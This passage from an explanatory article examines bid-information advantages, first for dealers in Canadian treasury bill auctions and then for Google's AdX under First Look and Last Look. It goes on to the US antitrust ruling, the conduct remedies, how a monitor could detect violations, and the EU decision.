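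Hortaçsu and Kastl found no evidence that dealers were learning about the value of the bills. That conclusion is safer for the three-month bills than for the twelve-month ones. An early version of the research, *Testing for Common Values in Canadian Treasury Bill Auctions* (Hortaçsu and Kastl, 2008), rejected private values for twelve-month bills. A 2010 version, *Informational Advantage and Information Structure*, did not reject them for either maturity. The result may not carry over to bonds, because their value is more uncertain and dealers in bond auctions have a much more pronounced habit of waiting for customers' orders.

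### What the dealers' early look is worth

In the example, a dealer who never sees the customer's order bids 9 and earns 9 × 9/20 = 4.05 on average. Suppose that a large order arrives half the time, and that when none arrives, the dealer can infer that the cutoff will be between 0 and 10. Without an order, the dealer still bids 9 but wins 90% of the time, for an average of 8.10. With an order, the dealer bids 14 and wins 40% of the time, for an average of 1.60. The overall average is 4.85, of which 0.80, or 16%, comes from knowing before bidding whether an order has arrived.

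In the published version of their paper, Hortaçsu and Kastl estimate that what dealers learn about competition from customers' bids accounts for 13% to 27% of dealers' expected profits. The estimate was 32%, or about half a basis point (0.005 percentage points), in the 2008 version and 13% to 35% in the 2010 version. The estimates have come down somewhat, but in every version this information accounts for a substantial part of what dealers earn in these auctions.

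The dealers' gain here is not the government's loss. In the example, the dealer responds to a large customer order by bidding more, which helps the government. The customer is more likely to lose out, since their order has made the dealer a tougher competitor. A 2023 version of *Entry and Exit in Treasury Auctions*, by Allen, Hortaçsu and colleagues, describes the same reaction, in which a dealer who sees an aggressive customer bid expects more competition and adjusts its bid.

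Customers know that dealers use their bids. According to Investment Executive, Hortaçsu and Samita Sareen found that customers protect themselves by delaying their orders. Ivanov and Nesterov suggested that Russian firms might do the same for fear of a leak. Delaying works only if it leaves the dealer no time to react, and a dealer who needs just a few seconds will usually have enough time. A customer who waits longer risks missing the auction.

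Letting all customers send sealed bids straight to the government would end dealers' early look at those bids. But it would also take away part of the dealers' reward for committing to bid regularly. Some dealers are already leaving the auctions while hedge funds enter, as Allen, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) document using more than twenty years of Canadian data. According to the 2023 version of the paper, hedge funds add competition but don't commit to taking part, so demand becomes more volatile. A government that seals customers' bids may therefore have to pay dealers in some other way.

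Hortaçsu and Kastl's estimate may also be outdated because of the shift. If hedge funds bid through dealers and fewer dealers remain, each dealer may now see a larger share of the competing demand.

### How a bid reaches the publisher's ad server

When someone opens a news page, the publisher sells the ad space before the page finishes loading. Each showing of an ad is called an impression. Exchanges collect bids from advertisers, and the publisher's ad server decides which ad to show. Google owns both the leading ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and a large exchange, AdX. It also owns tools that many advertisers use to bid.

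DFP runs the auction on behalf of the publisher, who wants the highest price, whichever exchange it comes from. But Google, which operates DFP, earns a fee when AdX makes the sale, so it has a stake in one of the participants.

Publishers began using header bidding in the mid-2010s to get more exchanges to compete. It takes its name from the code in the header of a web page. With AdX outside the header auction, a bid took this path:

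1. The code asks several rival exchanges for bids. Each runs its own auction among its advertisers and returns its best offer.
2. The code picks the highest offer and passes its price to DFP.
3. DFP gives AdX that price as a floor (a reserve price for this impression).
4. AdX runs an auction among its own advertisers. If one of them beats the floor, AdX wins the impression. Otherwise the header bidder wins.

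By step 3, the rival exchanges can no longer change their offers, but AdX has not yet made its own. This advantage is called Last Look. In its lawsuit against Google, the rival Index Exchange compares it to opening the envelope with the winning bid and then bidding after everyone else (PPC Land, 2026).

AdX ran second-price auctions at the time, so its advertisers could bid what the impression was worth to them without seeing the rival offer or even knowing that it existed. The floor then made the winner pay just enough to beat that offer. In effect, AdX had a right of first refusal on every header bid.

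### First Look is a different advantage

First Look is older, dating to 2010, before header bidding, according to Index Exchange. Under it, DFP let AdX buy an impression before other exchanges could bid, as long as AdX met a floor price. That floor was typically based on the average price rivals had paid in the past, not on what they would have offered for this particular reader.

Under First Look, AdX bought the impression before any rivals had bid, so there were no rival bids to leak. Encrypting every bid would have stopped Last Look but not First Look. Ending First Look requires the ad server to request bids from all the exchanges before it sells the impression.

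This example follows the sale of one impression, with prices per thousand, the usual unit in advertising. An advertiser on a rival exchange values the impression at $4.00, and that exchange has paid $1.50 on average in the past. Two AdX advertisers are also interested. One values the impression at $2.00, and the other values it at either $3.00 or $5.00. The example assumes that everyone in a first-price auction bids 70% of their value, and it ignores fees and any tie at the floor. The table shows what happens in each case.

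| | First Look | Last Look | All bids sealed, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AdX advertiser's value is $3.00** | AdX wins, pays $2.00 | AdX wins, pays $2.81 | Rival wins, pays $2.80 |
| **AdX advertiser's value is $5.00** | AdX wins, pays $2.00 | AdX wins, pays $2.81 | AdX wins, pays $3.50 |

Under First Look, AdX's second-highest bid sets the price, and the rival's advertiser cannot offer $2.80. Header bidding includes that offer, which raises the publisher's revenue to $2.81. The publisher receives at least the best rival offer, but AdX pays only what it needs to win. In the first row, Last Look lets AdX win the impression over the advertiser who values it most, but the publisher loses no money. In the second row, AdX would have won without Last Look, which reduces the publisher's revenue by $0.69.

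The exchange could also adjust its own fee. AdX usually kept about 20% of what the advertiser paid, so if an advertiser was willing to pay $3.00, the publisher would receive at most about $2.40, less than the header bid of $2.80. If AdX cut its fee to 6% for this impression, the publisher could receive up to $2.82. Google called varying the fee from one impression to the next "dynamic revenue share." An exchange that doesn't know the amount to beat can't tell whether a fee cut is necessary or large enough.

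The earlier example with one slow and two fast bidders gives a rough idea of what Last Look is worth, because a header bidder facing two AdX advertisers is in the slow bidder's position. In that example, the early look reduced the seller's revenue by 9% and the slow bidder's expected profit by more than half. The real figures depend on how many advertisers each exchange has and how strong they are.

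Some figures in the lawsuits measure the effects of practices other than AdX seeing rivals' offers. PPC Land reports that the ad company Teads, which sued Google in August 2026, claims rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more impressions between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads, Google's buying tool, had bid through them as its competitors do. That figure concerns where Google Ads sent its bids, which would have mattered even if AdX had never seen a rival's offer.

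### What the court found and how Google defended itself

On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers, where it had a 91% share, and for open-web display ad exchanges. The US Department of Justice and a group of states, which brought the case, lost on a third claim about advertisers' ad networks.

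The court also found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX and its ad server, DFP, so publishers who wanted AdX's real-time bids had to use DFP. This made Last Look harder to escape, because leaving DFP meant losing much of the demand from Google's advertisers. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists First Look and Last Look among the policies that disadvantaged competitors and strengthened the monopoly.

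Google argues that Last Look was a by-product of header bidding, which other companies devised, and not a feature it set out to build. DFP already used the best price from other sources as a floor for AdX, and header bids became one more source. In its remedies proposal, Google (2025) calls First Look and Last Look "auction effects".

This may well explain how Last Look began. But a rule that is harmless when rival prices are old averages leaks bids once those prices are live, and the auction's operator can see that change. The publisher's guarantee of at least the best rival offer is also a weaker defense than it sounds, because AdX's advertiser might have paid more without the leak, like the one with a value of $5.00.

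Google says it stopped both practices years ago (PPC Land, *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*, 2026). Last Look ended in 2019, when AdX moved to a first-price auction in which its advertisers bid without first learning the best header bid.

The same overhaul took away a defense that publishers had used against Last Look, which was to set a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges. Google's unified pricing rules, introduced in 2019, stopped publishers from doing this. Before then, the publisher in the example could have required AdX to beat the best header bid by $0.50. The advertiser who values the impression at $3.00 would then have lost to the rival, and the one who values it at $5.00 would have paid $3.30 instead of $2.81.

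### Conduct rules instead of a sale

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winner in DFP, and sell the rest of DFP if competition had not returned after three years. Judge Brinkema rejected all three proposals on September 2, 2026, in a two-page order that PPC Land quotes in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). She accepted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed, with some changes.

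Four of these rules bear on bid information:

- AdX must make its real-time bids available to rival ad servers, so publishers can leave DFP without losing them.
- DFP must work with other exchanges in the same way as it does with AdX.
- Google may not use First Look or Last Look for display ads on the open web.
- Google must drop its unified pricing rules, so publishers can again set different floors for different bidders.

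The first rule needs care because it sends live AdX bids to companies that may have exchanges of their own. A rival ad server could show AdX's bid to its own exchange before that exchange bids, as DFP once did with header bidders' bids. Whoever picks the winner has to see the bids, but nobody who sees them should still be able to bid or help a bidder. A publisher choosing a new ad server should ask how it prevents this.

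In her written opinion, unsealed later in September, the judge called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports. By Montoya's account, she considered a breakup too complex and thought that data sharing and interoperability would achieve the same result. She also accepted Google's argument that courts don't order sales in tying cases, noted that the plaintiffs had not secured a buyer, and thought AI might destabilize the market for open-web display ads.

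The rules will last six years, not the fifteen the plaintiffs sought. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee them. Montoya, a critic of the ruling, points out that the judge rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. The data-sharing and interoperability rules also don't apply to DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers.

A sale would have removed the reason to favor AdX, because an independent ad server gains nothing by showing one exchange the others' bids. The conduct rules leave Google with that motive and rely on others to notice if it acts on it. The Justice Department's lawyer argued that this would entangle the court in endless litigation. Google's lawyer replied that conduct rules could be in place within 12 to 18 months and that a publicly traded company is accountable enough to follow them. Speed is a real advantage, since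 appeals could have delayed a sale for years. But Montoya says the plaintiffs had evidence that Google repeatedly found new ways to favor itself when it phased out old ones. The judge gave this little weight, reasoning that a sale isn't meant to guarantee that a company will never break the law again.

A ban on Last Look is at least easier to check than many conduct rules. The monitor can compare when DFP receives each rival bid with when AdX fixes its own bid and fee. It can also examine the winning margins. If two unrelated bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $5, the higher one wins by a cent or less only about 0.4% of the time. An exchange with a last look can win that narrowly whenever its own advertisers leave the price at the floor. Narrow wins could have an innocent explanation, such as software that has learned what rivals usually bid, so the monitor would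 need the timing records as well.

The order left the two sides to draft a final judgment together, but they disagreed on the wording. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reported on October 6 that the Justice Department wanted AdX open to rivals within six months, while Google wanted twelve. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months, or longer where local law requires it. The two sides also disputed the monitor's powers and access to data. The Justice Department has welcomed the conduct rules but has not ruled out appealing the refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

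### The European decision

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on September 5, 2025, for abusing its position between 2014 and 2025. Among other things, the Commission found that DFP favored AdX, for example by giving it advance notice of the value of the best rival bid it had to beat.

The Commission also objected that Google's buying tools favored AdX when placing bids. Its decision covers practices including Project Poirot, a 2017 program in DV360. Index Exchange alleges that Poirot cut bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% while sending full bids to AdX. An advertiser should bid less on a first-price exchange than on a second-price one, so lower bids aren't suspicious in themselves, but with two bidders and uniform values the right reduction is only 50%. Lower bids on rival exchanges also made Last Look more valuable, because they reduced the price that AdX had to beat.

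In November 2025, Google offered the Commission conduct rules that closely resemble those the Virginia court later adopted, and in January 2026 it asked the EU's courts to annul the decision. The Commission disagrees with Judge Brinkema about the remedy. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Commission's position as that only the sale of part of Google's services would fix the problem. The Commission had not yet ordered a sale when the Virginia court ruled in September 2026.
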